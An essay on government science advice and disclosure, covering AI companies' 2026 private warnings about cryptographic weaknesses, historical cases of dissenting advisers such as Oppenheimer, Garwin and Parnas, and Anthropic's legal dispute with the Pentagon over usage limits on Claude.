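On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies were the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in the White House; CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency; and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the most sensitive American networks. They saw no immediate threat but called for faster upgrades.

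Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, so the companies urged everyone to adopt them. They expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

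VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private conversations had been going on since the summer. Google was less involved. The companies also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research, partly because it feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. The NSA then went public sooner than the companies had expected.

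AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the joint statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing, but the statement's wording is less definite. The companies defended such tests and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, but they did not say whether they had paused. Either way, the request shows that outsiders who privately warn a government should expect that it may try to direct their research as well as act on the result.

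Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

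The two governments gave different advice about speed. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The NCSC recommended "a measured approach" for most users and kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should finish the highest-priority work by 1 January 2031. The American advice was aimed at secret networks, which explains some of the difference. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that the whole migration is due to end in 2035 and that post-quantum methods already protect 70% of British internet traffic. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, called the 2031 date "too long".

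The British confirmation adds some support for the finding, because a second agency with code-breaking expertise was willing to vouch for it. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's own eavesdropping agency, and got its information from the NSA, so this was hardly an independent check.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST, the agency that sets American civilian standards, named no algorithms, and that the experts who knew more had apparently promised to keep quiet. This secrecy left outsiders trying to work out what was broken from the list of methods that the NSA wanted removed. A vague warning can therefore give clues to skilled attackers while confusing ordinary administrators. Soghoian also feared that panic would lead to rushed upgrades that knock out important systems. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings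 spark confusion*, reported that other experts spent the day after the announcement urging calm and pointing out that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Anthropic had handled less dangerous findings differently. In July it published details of two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because neither affected a system in use. On 30 November it published four papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers could read these papers and explain within days why they posed no practical threat. The NCSC agreed that an attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Outsiders could not check the secret findings in this way and had only officials' word about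 them.

Withholding the methods was clearly right while so many systems remain exposed. The case for withholding the dates is weaker. The dates might help a rival guess how much work the discovery took, but they would also let the public judge whether the government and the companies waited too long.

### A recipient that gains from secrecy

The NSA is the obvious agency to tell about a weakness in encryption, because it has the mathematicians to check it. It is also the American agency with the most to gain from keeping the weakness secret, since a flaw that exposes American messages exposes foreign ones too. Soghoian noted that nobody without access to classified information can tell whether the NSA already knew. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thought it favoured secrecy and doubted that it covers attacks on the mathematics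 behind encryption.

The NSA's public conduct so far favours defence. It warned the public within months and pressed for the new standards, which will also stop its own code-breakers from exploiting the weakness. But new standards cannot protect old messages that have already been copied, and a head start of a few months would be valuable to an agency that wanted to read them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* described how intelligence agencies, including American ones, already store encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later.

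But unlike with fission, governments can defend against the cryptographic weakness by changing their encryption, without developing an attack of their own. The companies could therefore tell everyone to make that change without revealing how to exploit the flaw, an option Frisch and Peierls did not have.

### Publication or a private warning

A private warning gives a government time to respond, and how much time depends on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose rivals have a constant chance of making it at any moment and take two years on average. The chance that the secret lasts for *t* years is e^(−*t*/2), which is 78% for half a year, 14% for four years and 1% for nine.

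If that rate were right, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a good chance of upgrading their systems before a rival found the flaw, but a country that took until 2031 or 2035 would probably be too late. The two-year figure is invented and may be too long, since two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. Secrecy can protect a repair that a few organisations can make quickly, but a repair that millions of organisations must make has to begin with a public warning, even if the method stays secret.

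The table applies this reasoning to the four cases, with estimates for how soon others would have got there.

| Finding | Is there a defence short of copying the threat? | How soon would others find or make it? | Does the recipient gain from secrecy? | Best available course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | No | Weeks | Yes, a possible weapon | Hold back results if every laboratory agrees; attach proposals for control to any warning |
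| Airborne H5N1, 2011 | Partly: vaccines and surveillance | Perhaps a few years | Little | Decide before the experiment; share results with health agencies in affected countries |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Yes: nobody makes it | A decade or more | Little | Publish the warning early, without methods |
| Weak cryptography, 2026 | Yes: new standards | Possibly months | Yes, for a code-breaking agency | Short private warning, then a public one; withhold methods until most systems have changed |

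Nuclear fission is the hard case, because publishing the findings helped every government, and a private warning helped one government build the bomb. An outside expert in that position may do best to delay publishing the most useful results and tell officials in more than one country that they will all face the same danger. This would have been very difficult in 1939, with Germany about to start a war.

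Whether to tell one government or several also depends on the defence. If the defence is safe to share, there is little reason to keep it from anyone, and allies that hear late lose time for no benefit. Sharing the attack itself is riskier, because each extra recipient adds a chance of theft. Selected companies heard early about the cryptographic weaknesses because they run much of the internet. Cloudflare was one of them, and its head, Matthew Prince, confirmed that it had been briefed but could not share the details, according to LBC. Telling these companies early is sensible, although it gives large firms a head start over small ones.

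No existing body is well placed to make the final decision. Scientists tend to favour publication, companies have reputations to protect, and a security agency may want to use the discovery. The flu board was at least a named group that voted and gave reasons, and its members could dissent in public. A similar panel, with security clearances and some members from outside the intelligence agencies, could review a secret finding and set a date for warning the public.

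Until such a panel exists, the finder has to negotiate a date for warning the public. The best time to do this is before handing over the full details, while the agency still needs the finder's help. The finder can propose a public warning after, for example, 60 days, with an extension only if the agency shows that repairs are under way. The agency may refuse, and in some countries it can order silence. But a finder who has asked will know sooner whether the agency means to repair the weakness or keep it for its own use.

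## What advisers can do when they are ignored or dismissed

Governments often reject good advice, and sometimes they also dismiss the adviser. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two choices for people who are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Loyal people complain for longer before they leave.

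### Exit and voice

Officials listen more carefully to an adviser who might resign, but only if the resignation would embarrass them. A quiet resignation may even help them, because they can then appoint someone more agreeable.

Hirschman observed that American officials who opposed the Vietnam War felt more needed in government as the policy got worse, which gave them a reason to stay even as their reasons to resign grew. He also pointed out that nobody can fully escape a public danger by resigning. An adviser who resigns over a bomb stops helping to build it but still has to live with it, so resigning usually makes most sense for someone who plans to speak out afterwards.

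The table lists six options, roughly from the quietest to the loudest.

| Option | Exit or voice | Usual cost | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private appeal | Voice | Little, though officials may start to distrust the adviser | Possibly helped to bring about the partial test ban of 1963 |
| Written dissent | Voice | Opponents may later use it against the author | A record of the argument, but no change of policy in 1950 |
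| Testimony | Voice | Access, sometimes for a whole committee | Helped to end the American supersonic airliner in 1971 |
| Resignation | Exit | Pay, access and influence over details | Made software a public issue in missile defence in 1985 |
| Public criticism | Voice, often after exit | Clearances, contracts or a seat | Draws attention, but rarely stops a weapon by itself |
| Legal action | Voice | Money and time | Has opened files and undone some punishments |

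A private appeal can fail and bring the adviser under suspicion. In May 1944 Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist advising the British and American atomic bomb project, urged Winston Churchill to consider telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping this would make international control possible. Churchill disliked the idea, and in September he and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated and to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

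Andrei Sakharov had more success than Bohr. In 1962, talks on a nuclear test ban were stuck over how to check for underground explosions, and he suggested to the minister in charge of the Soviet weapons programme that the ban leave them out. The 1963 treaty did so. Western governments had already made similar proposals, so Sakharov's part may have been small. But he was offering his government a way out of a deadlock, while Bohr was asking Churchill to give up a secret that Churchill valued.

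### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, asked for an opinion from its General Advisory Committee, which Robert Oppenheimer chaired.

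The eight members who met at the end of October all opposed the crash programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but objected that the bomb had no upper limit on its power, so using it would mean killing civilians on an enormous scale. They also thought the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing atomic weapons. They recommended strengthening this arsenal by producing more nuclear material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield.

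The committee disagreed about how firmly to refuse. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the country should never build the bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately that it should first invite other countries to promise not to develop one. They argued that such a promise would need little inspection, because other countries could probably detect a test from outside.

The commission itself voted three to two against the programme, but President Truman overruled it on 31 January 1950 after a meeting of about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and his advisers told him they could. The committee's counterargument, which was harder to make in so short a meeting, was that the United States would not need the bomb even if the Soviets had one.

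It is still unclear whether Truman lost an opportunity. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited without much danger. But Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness. This is strong evidence against the idea of a mutual promise, but weaker evidence against York's argument, which did not depend on Soviet restraint.

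The General Advisory Committee's report opposing the hydrogen bomb stayed secret until the 1970s, so its dissent could not influence the public. In February 1950, twelve physicists outside the committee, including Hans Bethe, publicly asked the government to promise never to use a hydrogen bomb first, but it made no such promise. That spring the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* cut parts of an article by Bethe and burned about 3,000 printed copies of the magazine.

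### Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with a clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the next month. He could resign or have a hearing, and he chose the hearing.

The charges against J. Robert Oppenheimer dealt mainly with his communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. His defense was weakened by his admission that in 1943 he had told security officers a false story about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the officials who kept him on during the war had known about most of his past. The hearing was also unfair, because the FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed on what it learned to the Atomic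 Energy Commission.

In May 1954 the hearing board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision four to one in June. Its majority relied on his character and associations, and said it gave no weight to his opinion of the bomb. That reasoning made the decision easier to defend, but the board had already shown other advisers that a lack of enthusiasm for a weapons programme could count against them.

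The Atomic Energy Commission could have stopped asking for Robert Oppenheimer's advice without revoking his security clearance in 1954. The physicist Isidor Rabi told the hearing board that "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period". A government is entitled to choose its advisers, but it does not need to brand one a security risk to replace him. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision because the process had been flawed.

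### Garwin and the supersonic airliner

In 1969 Richard Garwin, a member of JASON and the President's Science Advisory Committee, led a review for the White House of a plan to subsidise an American supersonic airliner. His panel recommended that the government stop funding the aircraft. President Richard Nixon kept the report secret and continued to ask Congress for money for the project.

Garwin testified against the supersonic airliner to congressional committees in 1970. He relied on public information and did not reveal what his panel had told the president. He said that a single supersonic airliner taking off would make as much noise as about 50 jumbo jets. Congress ended the airliner's funding in March 1971.

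His testimony probably mattered, because few critics knew the engineering as well as he did. But economists had also attacked the airliner's finances, and campaigners had spent years warning about sonic booms. Two citizens sued for the secret report under the Freedom of Information Act. In April 1971 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the act covered the White House science office, and the government released the report that August, five months after the vote.

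Some of Garwin's colleagues had also opposed Nixon's missile defence plans in public. After his re-election in 1972, Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and did not replace them. In 1973 he abolished the White House science office. Historians usually name the disputes over the airliner and missile defence among the causes, along with Nixon's distrust of academics and his wish for a smaller White House staff. Congress created a new science office in 1976, but the president had no comparable committee of outside scientists until 1990.

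Garwin lost little, since he had a job at IBM and continued to advise governments for decades. Advisers who had not testified and later presidents lost more. An adviser thinking of speaking out should therefore consider what may happen to the panel, although the panel is not worth much if it can survive only by keeping quiet.

### May advisers oppose in public what they advise on in private?

Officials have a reasonable case for expecting advisers to keep their disagreements out of public view. They want candour in private, and they can point out that a president who expects advisers to testify for the president's opponents will choose advisers for their obedience. An adviser's public criticism also carries extra weight because of the official position the president gave them.

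Part-time advisers are also citizens, and many were experts on the subject before the government asked for their help. If joining a panel meant giving up the right to discuss the subject, a government could silence its best critics by appointing them. Congress also needs expert advice before it votes on funding, and the executive branch may employ or consult most of the people who can provide it.

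In October 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chairman of the official advisory council on drug misuse after Nutt publicly criticised the government's decision to tighten the law on cannabis. Johnson said that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several other council members resigned. In March 2010 the government published principles that allow its scientific advisers to disagree with its policies in public, provided they respect confidentiality and make clear in what capacity they are speaking.

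These principles are close to what Garwin did. They suggest that an adviser has not betrayed a confidence if a well-informed person who had never sat on the panel could have given the same testimony. Telling the client before testifying is also courteous and usually wise. The hardest case is when a minister misrepresents the panel's advice. An adviser should then be free to say that the account is wrong, even if the details have to remain secret.

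### Parnas and missile defence software

In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization set up a panel on the computing that missile defence would need. David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined for $1,000 a day. He resigned that June and explained why in short essays published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had worked for the US Navy for years and did not object to military research, so his critics could not dismiss him as a pacifist.

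His argument began with a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure it will carry 15. Software has no such continuity, because changing one digit can send a program down a completely different path. Engineers also can't test every path. For example, a program that depends on 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, combinations. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take about 36 years.

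Programmers normally find a program's errors by using it, then correct them. Parnas argued that they could not do this with missile defence software. Nobody could know exactly what the Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, or stage a realistic test with thousands of them. Parts of the computer network might be destroyed during the attack, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix a fault. He considered the proposed remedies, including automatic programming, artificial intelligence and mathematical proofs of correctness, and concluded that none would make the software trustworthy.

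He argued that nobody could know beforehand that the defence would work, though he did not claim that it never could. The United States would therefore have to keep its nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union, fearing that the defence might work, would build more.

The colleagues who stayed, known as the Eastport Group and led by the computer scientist Danny Cohen, reported in December 1985. They agreed that the designs proposed so far were poor, because contractors had chosen the weapons first and left the software until later. But they thought a different design could work, with many battle stations that needed little coordination, so that a failure in one would not bring down the rest. Engineers could then test a few stations and infer how a large number would perform.

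This answer works only if the stations fail independently. Suppose a defence has 100 stations, each with a 5% chance of failing because of a software error. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than 15 stations fail is less than 1 in 10,000. If all the stations run the same program, and an attack that triggers an error in one triggers it in all, the chance that all 100 fail is 5%. Parnas also argued that the stations would have to share information to tell warheads from decoys, which would bring back much of the complexity.

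In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, came close to Parnas's position, warning of a significant chance that a missile defence system would fail catastrophically in its first wartime use. The colleagues who stayed may also have had some influence. By 1990 the programme favoured thousands of small interceptors that could each find a target alone. This design was consistent with their advice, though there were other reasons for choosing it.

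Parnas later recalled colleagues telling him that his resignation would not stop the programme, and that they might as well put the money to good use. They were right about the programme, which continued as the Strategic Defense Initiative until 1993. But his essays let Congress and the public judge an argument that might otherwise have remained inside the panel. He could do this more easily than most advisers because he had a university post and the essays contained no secrets.

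### The dismissals of April 2025

Advisers can also lose their seats without having dissented. The Department of Defense's order *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members*, dated 23 April 2025, ended the service of all members of the committees covered by a recent review. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes". The officials responsible for each committee had two days to tell the members and 30 days to recommend new ones.

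The order did not apply to members appointed by the president or Congress, as Maher reported in *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (2025). The Deputy Secretary could also keep individuals a committee needed for national security reasons. The Defense Policy Board and the Defense Science Board lost their members, according to Raw Story's *'Bold changes'*.

The review had begun with a memo dated 7 March, according to *Pentagon launches review of advisory boards* (Bertuca, 2025). The memo stopped most of the committees' work and spending. Each sponsor had 14 days to report on its committee's members, costs and results, and one page to explain how the committee's advice had benefited the country and fitted priorities such as "restoring the warrior ethos". The memo also announced the end of a committee on diversity and the withdrawal of its members' security clearances.

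*Pentagon chief removes service members of panels subjected to a recent review* (Jones, 2025) reports that the Pentagon also said publicly that it wanted to use its resources efficiently. Neither memo accuses any member of giving bad advice. Before Hegseth, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin dismissed hundreds of advisers in early 2021 while he reviewed the same system. New leaders may reasonably want new advisers, but dismissing everyone at once also removes people who remember why earlier proposals failed. Some of the boards then stood empty for more than a year.

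Dismissing advisers can also disrupt their unfinished work. On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. They included the members of a board that was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

A court is unlikely to reinstate dismissed advisers, because in most cases the official who appointed them can remove them at will. They can still publish what is not secret, offer to testify, or give their unfinished work to a body that Congress or a foundation supports.

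### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 raised many of the same issues, but Anthropic was a supplier, not an adviser. An adviser can tell a ministry that a system is too unreliable for a task, but the ministry can still use it. Anthropic made its limits on use a condition of the contract.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to remove its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

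Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits by arguing that Claude could not yet control autonomous weapons reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about citizens. The limit on weapons concerned future use, since the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put any leading AI model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

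On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March in two letters, each under a different law. Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the letters had to be challenged in different courts, as Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains.

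### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's argument is about who should control an army. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a private company. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote in a post quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic and the DoW* that no company should set terms for the most sensitive military systems, because such terms "can change and are subject to interpretation". People who worry about the power of AI companies have reason to agree.

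Unclear limits can also be dangerous in a war. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to approve one. The Pentagon also learned that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), drawing on press reports that the company gave the court, identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but officials could reasonably wonder whether it would object next time.

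A company that trains a model decides what the model will refuse to do, and nobody can fully inspect the result. Even if Anthropic could not alter a model after delivering it, it could train the next one differently. Replacing Claude only in the Pentagon's own offices would not solve this problem, because contractors might build Claude into the systems they sell.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst also quoted by thezvi, called Lewin's principle entirely defensible but argued that the government should enforce it by cancelling the contract. Rabi had made the same point about Oppenheimer. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

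### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
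| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down this designation and the wider bans | Left the company excluded from Pentagon work |

Lin found the Pentagon's evidence weak. Its whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, and the government had since dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. In the memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk was growing. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have written this. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

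In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas focused on the word "manipulate" in the second law. In his view, Anthropic manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse some tasks, and its motives did not matter under the law. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", RedState reported. But he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that was open about its restrictions.

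The different laws explain why one designation could fall and the other survive, but not why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, which was a question of fact. The timing gives the Washington majority some support, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal. But Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject, and Michael complained about publicity in his own memo. The refusal probably started the dispute, and anger at the criticism helps to explain why the punishment went so far beyond ending a contract.

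Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. No decision was on the public record by 5 December.

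Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. This conflicts with RedState's account, in which Anthropic allowed weapons development and offensive cyber operations and had only two limits.

Anthropic's legal action has partly succeeded. Federal agencies other than the Pentagon may use its products, and military contractors may use them outside their Pentagon work. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. It has kept its two limits, though the Pentagon can get similar models from competitors that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

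### What the case means for others with a defence client

The Washington ruling matters most to companies that sell software or computing to the government. A supplier that builds a safety restriction into its product may now risk exclusion, even if it is open about the restriction and means well. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether the same reasoning could apply to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

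The firm also feared that the government might designate a company a supply chain risk merely for criticizing it. The ruling does not establish this, since the majority found that Anthropic's speech had not caused the designation. But a critic who also has a contract dispute with the government may now find it hard to prove whether the criticism or the dispute caused the punishment.

Advisers who only write reports have no product to restrict and no veto, so the Pentagon's main complaint against Anthropic does not apply to them, but they are easier to punish. An agency that dislikes a research centre's findings can let the contract lapse, as the Pentagon tried to do with JASON in 2019, without calling anyone a security risk or defending itself in court. Anthropic has survived its dispute with the Pentagon, but a centre that gets most of its income from one ministry could not survive a similar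 dispute with that ministry.

Michael also oversees the Pentagon's main science board and Project Meridian. Nothing suggests that he has punished an adviser for criticism, but an expert who wants to question the military's use of AI may have to deal with the same official who wrote the memo on Anthropic.

An organisation that both supplies and advises a government can keep the two jobs apart so that its warnings are harder to dismiss. When Amodei warned that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, officials could treat the warning as part of a negotiation. An independent tester with no contract at stake could have given the same warning more convincingly. Before any dispute begins, suppliers can agree with the government on how either side may end the contract. They can also keep careful records. Anthropic's polite emails to Michael helped the company in California, where Lin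 used them to reject the claim that it had privately put improper pressure on the Pentagon.

A refusal is stronger when competitors join it. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic, but by May both companies had agreements with the Pentagon.

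## Getting advice adopted and judging whether it made a difference

A government that follows an expert's advice may have planned to do the same thing anyway. JASON's 1995 study of nuclear testing, for example, supported a policy that President Clinton already favoured. Experts and their donors tend to claim credit in such cases, while officials seldom admit that an outsider changed their minds. Anyone studying which kinds of advice work therefore needs to check both accounts.

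### How to test a claim of influence

Advice can only have influenced a decision if it reached someone who could act on it before that person decided, so an assessor should start with dated documents. The assessor should also check whether anything distinctive in the advice, such as an unusual phrase or proposal, appears later in the government's own papers.

The assessor then asks what officials would probably have done without the advice, and what else might explain their decision, such as cost, a scandal or an election. The assessor also counts failures, because six publicized successes are less impressive if the group made 100 recommendations.

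Some documents are much better evidence than others. Suppose an assessor starts with a 30% chance that an expert's advice caused a decision, then learns that the expert met the minister beforehand. Such a meeting might take place in 95% of the cases in which advice matters, but also in 70% of those in which it does not, because ministers meet many experts. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises only to

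0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 37%

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that an expert's advice influenced a minister's order, then finds the expert's unusual wording in the order. If this would happen in 60% of the cases in which advice matters and 10% of the others, the chance rises to 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show why meetings are weak evidence of influence, since meetings often take place whether or not the advice matters. The best documents on military decisions often stay secret for decades, so any judgement about recent advice is provisional.

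### Two theories of how experts change policy

In a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", which are networks of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to promote. When officials do not understand a problem, they ask these experts for help. Some of the experts then take jobs in government and build their ideas into its routines, so their influence outlasts any one meeting.

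Haas had earlier found that governments supported a plan to clean up the Mediterranean more strongly where marine scientists and their allies had gained posts in the administration. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to weapons in the same 1992 issue. He argued that American strategists developed a theory of arms control around 1960, took it into government and spread it to Moscow, helping to make the 1972 treaty on missile defences possible.

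The main objection to crediting experts with a policy is that officials choose which experts to listen to. A government that already wants to limit missiles will promote experts who favour limits, and those experts will then seem to have caused the policy. Haas recognized this problem and told researchers to look for other explanations. The most convincing cases are those in which officials wanted something else before they heard from the experts.

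In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista, another American political scientist, argued that scientists and doctors who met their counterparts from the other side of the Cold War influenced Moscow's decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. The Soviet state was so centralised that most outsiders could not reach anyone with the power to change policy, but policy could change very quickly if someone persuaded the leader. When Mikhail Gorbachev opened up the political system in the late 1980s, opponents of reform could also make themselves heard, and the scientists found it harder to get their ideas carried out.

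Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth objected in 2000 that the Soviet economy could no longer support the arms race, so Gorbachev had to retreat and naturally took up ideas that justified doing so. This explains well why he wanted to spend less on weapons, but not as well why he chose particular proposals, some of which saved no money.

### Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, he heard that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. He thought this was a reason to give them up. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and many of its possible enemies could not, so it had nothing to gain from developing a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

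On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited research on them to defence. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) gives Meselson a prominent part. In its account, Nixon asked his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to look into the subject. Kissinger ran into Meselson, a Harvard colleague, at an airport and learned of scientists' objections. Meselson had already encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare.

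Government papers show that the Pentagon started the review. According to summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended an immediate review, and Kissinger then proposed one to Nixon. Laird later wrote on a memo, "As you know I requested this study".

Laird also had the clearest influence on the result. At a staff meeting that summer he said that the department should stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put Nixon's decision into effect, ends official use of the term in its first item. Separating the programmes made it easier to give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

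The Pentagon had its own reasons to doubt biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, wind and sunlight can ruin an attack, and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff were less willing than Laird to give the weapons up, so the military did not consider them useless. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that secret field trials had shown germs could kill on a huge scale.

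There was also pressure from Britain's proposal for a treaty against biological weapons and from heavy criticism of the American use of herbicides in Vietnam. Issues in Science and Technology also calls it plausible that defence planners feared biological weapons would become a "poor man's atomic bomb". This was Meselson's argument, so the fear may reflect his influence rather than a separate pressure, though planners could easily have thought of it themselves.

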